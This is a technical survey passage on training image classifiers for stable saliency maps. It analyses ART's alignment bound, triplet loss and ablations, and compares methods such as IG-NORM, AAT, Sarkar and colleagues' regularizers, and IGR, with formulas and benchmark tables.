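Etmann and colleagues measure the robustness of a classifier at an image $x$ by $\rho(x)$, the Euclidean distance to the nearest point that the classifier puts in another class. Take a linear classifier with two classes that decides by the sign of $z^\top x$. The shortest way to its decision boundary runs along $z$, so

$$\rho(x) = \frac{|z^\top x|}{\lVert z\rVert} = \lVert x\rVert\,|\cos\theta|,$$

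where $\theta$ is the angle between $x$ and $z$. The vector $z$ is also the input gradient. Among images of equal length, then, the ones far from the boundary are the ones nearly parallel to the gradient. For a general network with predicted class $c$ and $g(x) = \nabla_x f_c(x)$, they define the alignment as

$$\alpha(x) = \frac{|x^\top g(x)|}{\lVert g(x)\rVert}.$$

In a deep network, $\alpha$ and $\rho$ differ for two reasons. First, each layer adds constants called bias terms. A ReLU network without them satisfies $f_c(x) = x^\top g(x)$ exactly, as in the four-input network used earlier, whose output is $(4,3,2,1)\cdot(0.50, 0.51, 0.50, 0.50) = 5.03$. Biases add a remainder that is constant within each linear region. Second, the distance to a boundary depends on the difference between two logits, while a saliency map shows the gradient of one.

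Let $j$ be the class with the nearest boundary, $g^\dagger$ the gradient of $f_c - f_j$, and $\beta^\dagger$ the difference between the two remainders. If $\tilde\rho(x)$ is the distance to the boundary when we treat the network as linear around $x$, then

$$\tilde\rho(x) \;\le\; \alpha(x) + \lVert x\rVert\,\left\lVert \frac{g^\dagger}{\lVert g^\dagger\rVert} - \frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert}\right\rVert + \frac{|\beta^\dagger|}{\lVert g^\dagger\rVert}.$$

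When the last two terms are small, a robust network must be well aligned. A training method that raises alignment in the hope of gaining stability relies on the converse, which the inequality does not guarantee.

Etmann and colleagues tested the link between robustness and alignment on 16 MNIST networks and a series of ImageNet networks. They varied robustness by changing the weight of a penalty on the length of the loss's input gradient. On ImageNet, the median alignment rose with the median distance to the decision boundary. On MNIST it also rose, but levelled off at about the point where the biases began to dominate the difference between the top two scores.

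The relation was much weaker for single images. Alignment and distance were closely correlated on MNIST but showed no visible correlation on ImageNet. The median of the signed product $x^\top g/\lVert g\rVert$ on ImageNet was also about zero, so the gradient pointed away from the image for roughly half of the images. The median of $\alpha$, which drops the sign, therefore rose because these products spread more widely, not because the gradients generally turned towards the images.

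Alignment also depends on which pixel value counts as zero. For an image $(0.9, 0.5, 0.1)$ and gradient $(1, 0, -1)$, the cosine similarity is 0.55. Subtracting 0.5 from every pixel, as many training pipelines roughly do, raises it to 1. The first layer's biases can undo the shift, so the classifier and its saliency map stay the same.

Etmann and colleagues suggest training with the penalty $\lVert x\rVert^2\lVert g\rVert^2 - (x^\top g)^2$, which is zero when the gradient $g$ is a multiple of the image $x$. They warn that its first term also shrinks the gradient, which makes a network more robust even without alignment, so any benefit would be hard to attribute to alignment.

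### The bound behind ART

ART pursues stable attributions through the same alignment. Now let $g(x)$ be the gradient of the correct class's logit. Singh and colleagues want to limit the largest change in $g$ within the $\epsilon$-ball, and they do it in four lines. Subtracting and adding the two images changes nothing:

$$g(x+\delta) - g(x) = \big[g(x+\delta) - (x+\delta)\big] - \big[g(x) - x\big] + \delta.$$

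The triangle inequality then gives

$$\lVert g(x+\delta) - g(x)\rVert \le \lVert g(x+\delta) - (x+\delta)\rVert + \lVert g(x) - x\rVert + \lVert\delta\rVert.$$

The middle term is the first term at $\delta = 0$, so it cannot exceed the maximum of the first term over the ball. Taking the maximum on both sides,

$$\max_{\delta}\lVert g(x+\delta) - g(x)\rVert \;\le\; 2\max_{\delta}\lVert g(x+\delta) - (x+\delta)\rVert + \max_{\delta}\lVert\delta\rVert.$$

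In words, a gradient that stays close to the image throughout the ball cannot move far, because the image itself hardly moves.

The derivation never uses the fact that $x$ is an image. Put any target $t(x)$ in its place and the same steps give

$$\max_{\delta}\lVert g(x+\delta) - g(x)\rVert \;\le\; 2\max_{\delta}\lVert g(x+\delta) - t(x+\delta)\rVert + \max_{\delta}\lVert t(x+\delta) - t(x)\rVert.$$

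With a constant target, such as one fixed pattern for all images, the last term would vanish. The bound therefore supports aligning the gradient with a stable target, but choosing the image as that target needs a separate reason, such as the observation about adversarially trained networks.

### How much alignment the bound needs

ART trains with cosines, so it helps to restate the bound in angles, which also obey a triangle inequality. If the gradient makes an angle $\varphi$ with the image at both points, the angle between the two gradients is at most $2\varphi$ plus the angle between the two images. With $\epsilon = 8/255$ and pixel values that average 0.5, the angle between the images is at most 3.6 degrees, so the table leaves it out.

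| Cosine between gradient and image | Largest possible angle between the two gradients | Lowest possible cosine between them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 157° | −0.92 |
| 0.5 | 120° | −0.50 |
| 0.707 | 90° | 0 |
| 0.9 | 52° | 0.62 |
| 0.975 | 26° | 0.90 |

If each gradient has a cosine of 0.2 with the image, the two gradients can still point in almost opposite directions. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, so both gradients can align slightly with the image and differ in the remaining directions. To guarantee a cosine of 0.9 between the gradients, each needs a cosine of about 0.975 with the image, and at that level the saliency map is almost a copy of the image.

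Even when the gradient aligns well with the input, the ranking of the features can change. In the four-input network, the gradient has a cosine of 0.91 with the input both before and after features 2 and 3 swap ranks. The bound allows the two gradients to differ by up to 49 degrees, but they differ by only 15.

Singh and colleagues compared the cosine between image and gradient across the CIFAR-10 test set. It was higher for models trained with ART than for those trained ordinarily or adversarially, so the loss raises alignment. The ordering alone is not evidence for the bound, which is vacuous unless the cosines exceed about 0.7.

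### The triplet loss and its inner attack

ART's loss compares the image with two gradients, that of the correct class $y$ and that of $i^*$, the highest-scoring wrong class. The second serves as a negative example. With $d$ for one minus the cosine, the loss is

$$L_{\text{attr}}(x,y) = \log\Big(1 + \exp\big(d(g^{y}(x), x) - d(g^{i^*}(x), x)\big)\Big).$$

The ones cancel, so the exponent is $\cos(g^{i^*}, x) - \cos(g^{y}, x)$. The loss is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ when both gradients are equally aligned with the image, and it cannot fall below 0.13. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the cosines, cosines of 0.6 for $g^{y}$ and 0 for $g^{i^*}$ give the same loss as 0.3 and $-0.3$, although $g^{y}$ is much closer to the image in the first case. ART can therefore lower its loss by turning the wrong class's gradient away from the image, which does not tighten the bound.

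One training update runs as follows, with the settings that the paper uses for CIFAR-10.

1. Take a batch of images and add uniform random noise of up to $\epsilon = 8/255$ to every pixel.
2. Compute the gradient of $L_{\text{attr}}$ with respect to the pixels, move every pixel by $1.5/255$ in the direction of that gradient's sign, and clip the result to the $\epsilon$-ball. Do this three times.
3. At the resulting image $\tilde x$, find $i^*$ and compute both class gradients, using softplus with $\beta = 50$ in place of ReLU.
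4. Add the classification loss at $\tilde x$, computed with ordinary ReLU, to $0.5 \cdot L_{\text{attr}}(\tilde x, y)$.
5. Update the weights to reduce the sum.

So ART is a min-max method, although some descriptions of gradient alignment suggest that it replaces the inner search with a simple penalty. ART runs a three-step attack in every update, and each step needs second derivatives. The attack looks for the nearby image whose gradient is worst aligned, whereas PGD, used in adversarial training, looks for the one that the network classifies worst. Both parts of the loss then use ART's perturbed image, and the network never trains on the clean one.

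The attack is also fairly mild, because its three steps move a pixel by at most $4.5/255$ from its random starting value, a little more than half the radius of the ball.

### Which part of the loss does the work

Singh and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with several versions of the loss and attacked each network's IG maps with IFIA, using 50 steps of $1/255$ within the same ball of radius $8/255$. The last column of the table is accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack on the classification.

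| Training on CIFAR-10 | Top-100 intersection (%) | $\tau \times 100$ | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.25 | 49.17 | 0 |
| Adversarial (PGD, 10 steps) | 69.00 | 72.27 | 44.07 |
| Penalty on the change in the gradient | 74.78 | 71.40 | 15.15 |
| Euclidean distance between gradient and image | 68.41 | 69.75 | 16.64 |
| Cosine distance between gradient and image | 91.25 | 89.28 | 35.95 |
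| Full ART | 92.90 | 91.76 | 37.50 |

The fourth row is the Euclidean loss, which is the one the bound directly justifies. It did worse than penalising the change in the gradient, which is the left-hand side of the bound, and slightly worse than plain adversarial training. If the bound explained ART's success, the Euclidean loss should have performed well too.

Switching from the Euclidean loss to cosine produced nearly all of the gain, adding 23 points of top-100 intersection and almost 20 points of $\tau$. Singh and colleagues suspect that the Euclidean loss did worse because of a mismatch of scale, and a rough calculation supports this. If the gradient equaled a CIFAR-10 image whose pixels average 0.5, brightening every pixel by $8/255$ would raise the logit by about 48. No sensible classifier is that sensitive, so the Euclidean loss works against the classification loss, whereas the cosine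 loss constrains only the gradient's direction.

However, the comparison doesn't include a cosine loss between the gradients at the clean and the perturbed input. The penalty on the change in the gradient used a norm, while the best image losses used cosine, so they differ in both the target and the measure of similarity. Switching to cosine might have improved the gradient penalty as much as it improved the image loss. The ablation is therefore good evidence for using cosine but weak evidence for using the image as the target.

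The triplet's negative example added another 1.7 points to top-100 intersection and 2.5 to $\tau$. These gains are small, given that the table reports one figure per loss and no spread over repeated training runs. The choice of negative mattered more than its presence, since replacing the most likely wrong class with the least likely class lowered $\tau$ to 83.32, below its value for the loss with no negative.

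### Results on other data

Singh and colleagues ran the same comparison on SVHN (house numbers from street photographs), GTSRB (German traffic signs) and Flower (a small set of photographs in 17 categories). Each cell gives top-$k$ intersection and $\tau \times 100$, with $k = 1000$ on Flower and 100 elsewhere.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | ART |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 60.43 / 56.50 | 39.67 / 55.56 | 61.37 / 72.60 |
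| GTSRB | 68.74 / 76.48 | 86.13 / 88.42 | 91.96 / 89.34 |
| Flower | 38.22 / 56.43 | 80.84 / 84.14 | 79.84 / 84.87 |

ART's lead is largest on CIFAR-10. On GTSRB, it leads by six points on top-1000 intersection and by one on $\tau$. On Flower, adversarial training leads by one point on top-1000 intersection and ART leads by less than one on $\tau$, which is a tie given that the test set has 136 images.

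The SVHN results are odd. ART raises $\tau$ by 16 points over ordinary training but raises top-100 intersection by less than one, and adversarial training lowers the intersection by about 20 points. ART makes the ranking as a whole more stable, but the 100 most important pixels are about as easy to displace as under ordinary training.

The IG losses of Chen, Wu and colleagues scored lower than plain adversarial training on both datasets with reported results. Their better version reached 66.33 and 79.74 on Flower. Singh and colleagues copied these numbers from the earlier paper, so differences in set-up could explain part of the gap.

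The choice of attribution method matters more than any of these differences. All the figures so far are for IG, which multiplies the averaged gradient by the input. The attacker can hardly change the input, so this factor alone gives some stability. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training had a $\tau$ of 49 for IG but only 9.5 for the plain gradient. ART reached 70.31 for the plain gradient, with a top-100 intersection of 76.07%. That is a larger improvement than for IG, though the final level is lower. For GradSHAP, which averages over random baselines, ART reached a $\tau$ of 62.35 and a top-100 intersection of 48.31%.

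ART also resisted targeted attacks, in which the attacker tries to make an image's IG map match another image's. With ART, the original and attacked maps had a $\tau$ of 64.76 and a top-$k$ intersection of 70.64%, compared with 36.29 and 31.81% for adversarial training.

When Singh and colleagues let the inner attack raise the classification loss as well as the alignment loss, accuracy under the PGD attack rose from about 37.5% to 52.31%. But top-100 intersection fell from 92.90% to 74.24%, and $\tau$ from 91.76 to 77.86. The network with more robust predictions had less stable saliency maps, so despite the connection that Etmann and colleagues found on average, robust predictions and stable maps are not substitutes for each other.

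### Other targets

The bound's general form allows any stable target, and other groups have tried several. Most wanted robust predictions and measured accuracy under attack, so their results are only indirect evidence about rankings.

Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, took the target from a second network. They first trained a network adversarially and computed its SmoothGrad maps from 50 noisy copies of each image. They set every pixel within one standard deviation of the map's mean to zero. A new network then learned from clean images with the loss

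$$L_{\text{CE}} - \lambda_d\cos\big(g(x), I(x)\big) + \lambda_m\lVert g(x)\rVert,$$

where $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the classification loss and $I(x)$ the target map. This training has no inner attack, but the first network needed one, and for that reason they do not offer the method as a practical defence.

The study is useful here because of its controls. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy under attacks with perturbations of up to $8/255$, for networks with 84 to 86% clean accuracy.

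| Target for the gradient | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|
| None, only a penalty on the size of all class gradients | 2.51 |
| Robust network's map with its pixels shuffled | 1.87 |
| Ordinary network's SmoothGrad map | 1.84 |
| Robust network's plain gradient | 8.20 |
| Robust network's SmoothGrad map | 14.25 |

Shuffling the target's pixels changes only their arrangement and keeps the mean and spread of their values. Shuffling removes almost all of the benefit, so the benefit depends mainly on the target's content, not just on its being fixed. The best student still fell short of a comparable adversarially trained network, which reached 25.37%.

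In *Empowering a Robust Model with Stable and Object-Aligned Explanations*, Gali, Sarkar and Balasubramanian (2022) argue that there is a trade-off between the two properties. Adversarially trained networks produce maps that follow the object but are unstable under IFIA, while networks trained for stable attributions produce maps that are stable under the attack but are sparse and miss the object. All ten participants in a small user study agreed that the latter maps were not aligned with the object. To address this, they keep the min-max training on IG and add a loss term for the squared distance between the network's input gradient and that of an adversarially trained teacher.

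On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, the full method raised top-$k$ intersection from 46.12% to 72.33% when the network started from adversarial training. When it started from Chen, Wu and colleagues' IG training, top-$k$ intersection rose only from 72.08% to 73.49%. Both runs added the IG term and the teacher together, so the teacher may have contributed little to the first increase.

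Gali and colleagues also propose scores that multiply stability by similarity to a reference map from an adversarially trained network. The adversarially trained baseline has the same scores with and without the similarity factor, so its maps evidently receive perfect similarity. Since the new method copies the maps of such a network, its gains on these scores follow partly from the choice of reference.

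Using a teacher's map as the target also brings back the last term of the general bound. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the image by exactly $\delta$, but it can change the teacher's map a great deal, as the 46.12% figure shows. Computing the target once per clean image avoids this, and whether the match holds in the neighbourhood of that image then depends on the student.

An image's edge map can serve as the alignment target without a second network. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, found that the saliency maps of an ordinary ImageNet network were strongest in flat regions of the image. The correlation between the logarithms of saliency and edge strength was $-0.45$, against $+0.56$ in robust networks. They then trained a network to maximise the cosine between a class gradient and the edge map, using only clean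 images and no penalty on the gradient's length. Accuracy under a standard battery of attacks rose from 0 to 35.02%, compared with 56.16% for adversarial training.

Two variants of this loss failed. The first aligned the gradient of the classification loss with the edges, and its cosine term had not improved after 27 epochs. The second aligned the absolute values of the class gradient, which saliency maps usually show. The cosine rose but robustness did not, because the network had learned a shortcut in which the gradient flipped sign from pixel to pixel while its magnitude followed the edges. This qualifies the advice to take absolute values before computing a cosine. Absolute values match what the viewer sees, but they leave the signs unconstrained, so training can raise the cosine without improving robustness.

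People can also supply the target by marking which pixels should matter. The classifier in *Attri-Net* (2024) learns from pixel-wise annotations, and earlier work used bounding boxes. The usual aim is to stop a network from relying on shortcuts, such as a background that happens to go with one class. The training compares the annotation with a saliency map, and Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, point out that a fragile map is a poor signal to optimise. They use one objective that rewards stable explanations and discourages shortcuts, and they find that the quality of annotations matters more than their number. A mask has an advantage over the image as a target because it does not require bright pixels to be important.

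### Does an aligned map still show what the network uses?

ART changes the network but not the attribution method. The resulting saliency map is the correct input gradient of the trained network, so it is accurate in a narrow sense. It is less clear whether that gradient helps explain the network's decisions.

A network can in principle score almost perfectly on image alignment and on IFIA without changing a single prediction. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities using only the differences between them, so adding the same quantity to every logit, say $\tfrac{\kappa}{2}\lVert x\rVert^2$, leaves every probability unchanged for every input. But it changes each class's gradient from $g$ to $g + \kappa x$. When $\kappa$ is large, every saliency map is almost a scaled copy of the image, and the maps are very stable because an attack barely changes the image. A ReLU network can closely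 approximate such a term over the range of real images. Etmann and colleagues note that individual scores, unlike score differences, need not carry information about the classification.

ART's triplet loss closes most of this loophole. Adding a large common term to both gradients drives both cosines towards 1, which returns the loss to $\log 2$. A moderate common term can still lower the loss if the correct class's gradient is much shorter than the other, because adding the same vector turns a shorter gradient further. The version that uses only the cosine lacks this protection.

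The experiments suggest that real networks do not rely only on the loophole. A term common to all logits cannot affect accuracy under attack, yet the cosine loss reached 35.95% on CIFAR-10, compared with about 16% for the Euclidean losses. The edge-trained network's class gradients followed the edges more closely than those of adversarially trained networks (0.61 against 0.56), but the gradient of its classification loss, in which any common term cancels, followed them less closely (0.39 against 0.57). Part of the alignment may therefore be in a component that does not affect the prediction. Repeating the stability tests on the gradient of a difference between two logits would check this directly.

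Singh and colleagues also tested ART on locating birds in photographs. They drew a box around the bird from the saliency map and counted it as correct if it overlapped the true box by at least half. For a ResNet-50, boxes from the gradient map were correct in 50.2% of cases after ordinary training and 82.65% after ART. Boxes from class activation maps, which show where the last convolutional layer responds to the class, were correct in 60.37% of cases after ordinary training and 58.87% after ART. ART made the gradient match the bird much better but barely changed where the last convolutional layer responded to it. On a second architecture, both kinds of map improved by about four points, so the pattern may be specific to ResNet-50.

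Image alignment can also suppress information that a faithful map should contain. For example, a 3 differs from an 8 partly in its missing strokes. If the black background has the value 0, a nonzero gradient where a stroke is missing adds nothing to the dot product with the image but increases the gradient's norm, which lowers the cosine similarity. For the image $(1,1,0,0)$, the gradient $(1,1,0,0)$ has a cosine similarity of 1, while the more informative $(1,1,-1,0)$ has 0.82.

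Gali and colleagues object that ART fails when the object is darker than its surroundings or when there are bright pixels elsewhere. Suppose two pixels of a black cat have the value 0.1 and two pixels of snow have the value 0.9. A positive gradient that is nonzero only on the cat has a cosine similarity of 0.11 with the image, while one that is nonzero only on the snow has 0.99. Subtracting the average brightness, as Singh and colleagues do on CIFAR-10, reduces the problem. A negative gradient on the cat then scores 0.71, the same as a positive gradient on the snow. However, a gradient that covers both scores highest, so the loss still doesn't favour the cat over the background.

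*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023), however, gives a serious argument for aligning the gradient with the image. It splits an image into a signal, the parts that carry information about the class, and a distractor, the parts that are independent of it, and proves that the input gradients of the best possible classifier lie entirely on the signal. Changing a distractor such as the background doesn't affect this classifier's output, so the gradient there is zero. On this view, the noisy maps of ordinary networks reflect a flaw, sensitivity to irrelevant changes, and training that moves the gradient onto the object brings the network closer to the best possible classifier.

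The theorem supports gradients that lie on the object, but it does not imply that they should resemble the object's pixel values, which ART trains for. It also gives no way to tell the object from the snow. It describes an ideal classifier, and many people consult a saliency map because they suspect that their classifier is not ideal. If a network relies on a shortcut in the background, a loss that pulls its gradient towards the whole image can make the map look reasonable while the shortcut remains. Srinivas and colleagues themselves note that some attribution methods produce striking maps that are independent of the model's behaviour.

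## Aligning attributions at adversarially perturbed inputs

ART pulls the input gradient towards the image, so the maps of a clean image and its attacked copy resemble each other only because both resemble the image. A more direct loss penalises the difference between the two maps. This penalty is always combined with a classification loss, often the one from adversarial training, which could produce some of the stability without the penalty.

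### IG-NORM and IG-SUM-NORM

The two losses of Chen, Wu and colleagues use IG in an unusual way. An ordinary IG map explains a logit relative to a black image. Here IG explains the classification loss $\ell$ at the attacked image $\tilde x$, relative to the clean image $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}^{\ell}_i(x,\tilde x) = (\tilde x_i - x_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial \ell\big(x+t(\tilde x - x)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt.$$

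By completeness these scores add up to $\ell(\tilde x) - \ell(x)$, the rise in the loss that the attack causes. IG-NORM adds up their absolute values instead and trains with

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\ell(x) + \lambda\max_{\tilde x}\lVert \mathrm{IG}^{\ell}(x,\tilde x)\rVert_1\Big].$$

IG-SUM-NORM moves the classification loss to the attacked image as well:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\tilde x}\big\{\ell(\tilde x) + \beta\lVert \mathrm{IG}^{\ell}(x,\tilde x)\rVert_1\big\}\Big].$$

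Without the absolute values, and with $\lambda = 1$, IG-NORM would become $\ell(x) + \max[\ell(\tilde x) - \ell(x)]$, which is $\max \ell(\tilde x)$, the objective of adversarial training. So adversarial training already controls the sum of the scores, but positive and negative scores can cancel. In the four-input network, with the output used as $\ell$, swapping the second and third inputs leaves the output at 5.03. The ReLU unit is off for half of the path between the two inputs and on for the other half, so the average gradient is $(4, 2.5, 2.5, 1)$ and the scores are $(0, -0.025, 0.025, 0)$. The scores sum to 0, so adversarial training does not penalize this change, but their absolute values sum to 0.05.

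The norm is still a poor measure of reordering. The linear function $4x_1 + 2.5x_2 + 2.5x_3 + x_4$ has the same gradient everywhere, so no attack can change its saliency map. Yet the same swap gives this function the same scores and the same norm of 0.05. Each score is an averaged gradient times the distance its pixel moved, which is at most $\epsilon$, so the penalty mostly reflects the size of the loss gradient. Chen, Wu and colleagues prove that when the integral is approximated by its first term, the worst case over the ball is $\epsilon\lVert\nabla_x\ell\rVert_1$, an old penalty on the size of the gradient. A smaller gradient changes less in absolute terms, but the order of the pixels depends on relative sizes.

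Apart from the instability in deeper networks, training did not minimise the penalty effectively. At the end of training on MNIST, $\ell(x)$ was typically about 1, while the IG norm was still between 10 and 20.

Even so, IG-SUM-NORM had a higher top-$k$ intersection under IFIA than adversarial training on every dataset. The gain was 26 points on Fashion-MNIST, about 10 on MNIST and on Flower, and 5 on GTSRB. The gains in $\tau$ were smaller, between 0.016 and 0.069. IG-NORM also improved top-$k$ intersection on all four datasets, but its $\tau$ was slightly lower than that of adversarial training on Fashion-MNIST and Flower.

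### AAT and AdvAAT

Ivankay and colleagues return to the ordinary IG map of a logit with a black baseline, so their penalty concerns the map that a user would look at. With $r$ for the Pearson correlation between the maps at $x$ and $\tilde x$, the penalty is $(1-r)/2$. They propose two losses:

$$\text{AAT:}\quad \ell(x) + \lambda\max_{\tilde x}\frac{1-r}{2},\qquad\qquad \text{AdvAAT:}\quad \max_{\tilde x}\Big\{\ell(\tilde x) + \lambda\,\frac{1-r}{2}\Big\}.$$

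AAT trains the classifier on clean images and adds a penalty only for unstable maps. Its inner search is IFIA with the Pearson penalty as $D$, and it stops when the predicted class changes. AdvAAT also trains for stable predictions. Its search maximizes the sum of the classification loss and the Pearson penalty, and it continues after a misclassification because misclassified images are among its targets. Both searches use softplus only for the second derivative of ReLU, so the maps still come from the ReLU network.

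On Fashion-MNIST, Ivankay and colleagues varied $\lambda$ from 0 to 1.5. The stability of the maps increased until $\lambda$ was about 1 and then levelled off. AdvAAT's accuracy under attack fell as $\lambda$ rose, so there is a trade-off between the two loss terms.

### Treating pixels and classes differently

Sarkar, Sarkar and Balasubramanian (2020), in *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness*, argue that the losses of Chen, Wu and colleagues treat a given change in attribution score the same on important and unimportant pixels, and ignore the attribution maps of the wrong classes. They add a regularizer to address each problem.

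The contrastive regularizer applies a softmax to the IG map of the correct class at the attacked image, which turns it into a probability distribution $P_y$ over the pixels. It does the same for the most likely wrong class, giving $P_{i^*}$. With $U$ for the uniform distribution and KL for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another, the term is

$$L_{\text{contrast}} = \mathrm{KL}(U\,\Vert\,P_{i^*}) - \mathrm{KL}(U\,\Vert\,P_y).$$

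Lowering this loss term spreads the wrong class's map evenly over the image and concentrates the correct class's map on a few pixels. The term doesn't compare clean maps with attacked ones, so any gain in stability has to come indirectly, for instance because a concentrated map has a wider gap between its top pixels and the rest.

The weighted-change regularizer does compare them. Let $A_i$ be a pixel's IG score at the clean image and $\Delta_i$ the change in that score under attack. Then

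$$L_{\text{change}} = \sum_{i:\,A_i\Delta_i<0}|\Delta_i| \;+ \sum_{i:\,A_i\Delta_i\ge 0}|A_i\Delta_i|.$$

When a pixel's attribution score moves towards zero, the penalty is the size of the change. If it moves further from zero, the change is multiplied by the original score, so the same increase is penalized more for an important pixel.

The penalty is sensitive to the sizes of the scores but not to their order. Let $A = (4, 3, 2, 1)$. If the fourth score rises from 1 to 2.5, it overtakes the third, and the penalty is $1 \times 1.5 = 1.5$. If the first score rises from 4 to 4.5, the ranking stays the same, but the penalty is $4 \times 0.5 = 2$.

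Another problem is that Sarkar and colleagues define $\Delta$ as both $\mathrm{IG}(x,\tilde x)$ and the difference between the two ordinary IG maps with a black baseline. These have the same total but generally differ pixel by pixel. For $f(x) = x_1x_2$ and a move from $(1,1)$ to $(2,1)$, the ordinary maps are $(0.5, 0.5)$ and $(1, 1)$, so each score rises by 0.5. But $\mathrm{IG}(x,\tilde x)$ is $(1, 0)$, because a pixel whose value does not change gets a score of zero. For the same reason, IG-NORM's penalty generally differs from the change in the map that a user would see.

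The full loss is the classification loss at the attacked image plus both regularizers, each with weight 1. The inner search increases the same sum as IG-SUM-NORM with $\beta = 1$. It omits both regularizers, partly because the contrastive term needs an additional IG computation at each step.

Compared with IG-SUM-NORM, the method gained 3 to 9 points of top-$k$ intersection and 0.015 to 0.047 of $\tau$ on the four datasets. The comparison is not quite exact because the baseline scores exactly match those of Chen, Wu and colleagues, who describe them as averages, while Sarkar and colleagues describe their own as medians. Either regularizer alone gave part of the gain. On MNIST, top-100 intersection was 76.62% with the contrastive term, 77.88% with the weighted-change term and 81.00% with both, compared with 72.45% for IG-SUM-NORM.

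Sarkar and colleagues also ran experiments on Flower and GTSRB with the wider and deeper network that Singh and colleagues had used for ART. On this network, Sarkar and colleagues' method beat adversarial training in $\tau$ by 0.136 on Flower and 0.066 on GTSRB, compared with 0.034 and 0.037 on the smaller network. Its lead in top-$k$ intersection grew from 13.6 to 14.7 points on Flower but shrank from 8.3 to 6.0 on GTSRB.

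### IGR step by step

Wang and Kong simplify the recipe. Their Integrated Gradients Regularizer, IGR, takes an existing adversarial loss $L_{\text{adv}}$ and adds the cosine distance between two ordinary IG maps:

$$L_{\text{IGR}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[L_{\text{adv}}(\tilde x, y) + \lambda\big(1 - \cos(\mathrm{IG}(x), \mathrm{IG}(\tilde x))\big)\Big].$$

Their theorem relating cosine similarity to the expected $\tau$ is the reason for choosing cosine. One training update with PGD runs as follows.

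1. Compute the IG map of the correct class's logit at the clean image $x$, with a sum over $m$ points on the line from the black image.
2. Add uniform random noise of up to $\epsilon$ to every pixel.
3. Take $n$ PGD steps that raise the classification loss, projecting back into the $\epsilon$-ball after each. Call the result $\tilde x$.
4. Compute the IG map at $\tilde x$.
5. Add $\lambda$ times one minus the cosine between the maps to the adversarial loss at $\tilde x$, and update the weights.

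The ideal perturbation for the penalty would maximise $1 - \cos(\mathrm{IG}(x), \mathrm{IG}(\tilde x))$. Wang and Kong state this problem but do not solve it. Instead, they reuse the attacked image from the adversarial loss for the IG comparison, which avoids a second search. The search in step 3 then needs only first derivatives, because it never differentiates an attribution, and second derivatives are needed only in step 5.

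They combine IGR with the adversarial losses from standard adversarial training, TRADES and MART. TRADES adds a penalty for the difference between the output probabilities at the clean and attacked images, and searches for attacked images that increase this difference. MART also penalises the difference, but gives more weight to images for which the network assigns the correct class a low probability.

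| Loss | Classification loss at | Attribution penalty | What the inner search raises |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG-NORM | clean image | $\lVert\mathrm{IG}^{\ell}(x,\tilde x)\rVert_1$ | the penalty |
| IG-SUM-NORM | attacked image | $\lVert\mathrm{IG}^{\ell}(x,\tilde x)\rVert_1$ | classification loss and penalty |
| AAT | clean image | $(1-r)/2$ | the penalty |
| AdvAAT | attacked image | $(1-r)/2$ | classification loss and penalty |
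| Sarkar and colleagues | attacked image | contrastive and weighted-change terms | same sum as IG-SUM-NORM |
| IGR | attacked image | $1-\cos$ | the adversarial loss's own target |

IGR therefore does not search for the worst change in the map and can miss it. Suppose the four-input network outputs the correct class's logit and $\epsilon = 0.03$. All four gradient entries are positive, so an attack on the classification lowers every input by 0.03. The second input stays 0.01 above the third, so the ReLU unit stays off. The cosine between the IG maps at the clean and attacked inputs is 1.000, and the IGR penalty is zero. Swapping the second and third inputs changes each by only 0.01, but it reverses the order of their IG scores, changing the map from $(2.00, 1.53, 1.00, 0.50)$ to $(2.00, 1.00, 1.53, 0.50)$.

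A second mismatch is that IFIA discards any perturbed image whose predicted class has changed, whereas an attack on the classification tries to produce such images. Some of the maps that IGR compares therefore belong to images that an attribution attacker could not use. IGR may still work despite both mismatches, since a network that is smoother in one direction may be smoother in others, but the loss does not guarantee this.

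### Direction for the map, length for the prediction

Wang and Kong explain why they combine the two losses with a geometric picture. Treat each IG map as an arrow. The cosine depends only on the arrow's direction, which also fixes the order of the pixels. The length is related to the logit. If all scores are non-negative and the black image has a logit of zero, completeness gives

$$\lVert \mathrm{IG}(x)\rVert_2 \;\le\; \sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = f_y(x),$$

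so a long arrow guarantees a high logit for the correct class.

Suppose a two-pixel image has the map $(8, 2)$ and a logit of 10. One perturbed copy has the map $(4, 1)$. Its direction and pixel order are the same, so the cosine term is zero, but its logit has dropped to 5 and the model may now predict another class, which the adversarial loss penalizes. Another copy has the map $(2, 8)$. Its logit is still 10, so the classification loss may not change, but the pixel order has reversed and the cosine similarity is only 0.47, which the cosine term penalizes.

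The guarantee depends on the scores being non-negative, which IG scores often are not. For example, the map $(30, -25)$ has a length of 39 but a logit of only 5. The predicted class also depends on how a logit compares with the others. The picture is a sensible reason for using both terms, but it proves little about real networks.

It also suggests that the cosine term should not improve the predictions. Yet accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack rose in eight of Wang and Kong's nine comparisons, by up to 2.1 points. They call this a side-effect and leave the explanation to future work.

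### Which neurons fire

IGR also affects which ReLU units are active. If an attack does not change which units are active, the clean and perturbed images lie in the same linear region and have the same plain gradient map.

Wang and Kong derive a related result for IG in a network with one hidden layer, $f(x) = \sum_i u_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i^\top x) + c$. They assume that all the weights are independent draws from normal distributions with mean zero and that the pixels within each image vary little in brightness. Let $A$ be the event that a random unit fires for $x$, and $B$ the event that it fires for $\tilde x$. Then

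$$\cos(\mathrm{IG}(x), \mathrm{IG}(\tilde x)) \approx \frac{P(A\cap B)}{\sqrt{P(A)\,P(B)}}.$$

They call the right-hand side activation consistency, which equals 1 only when the same units fire for both images. The derivation has four steps.

1. The gradient is the sum of $u_i w_i$ over the units that fire. IG multiplies it by the pixel values, but these are nearly equal, so they drop out of the cosine.
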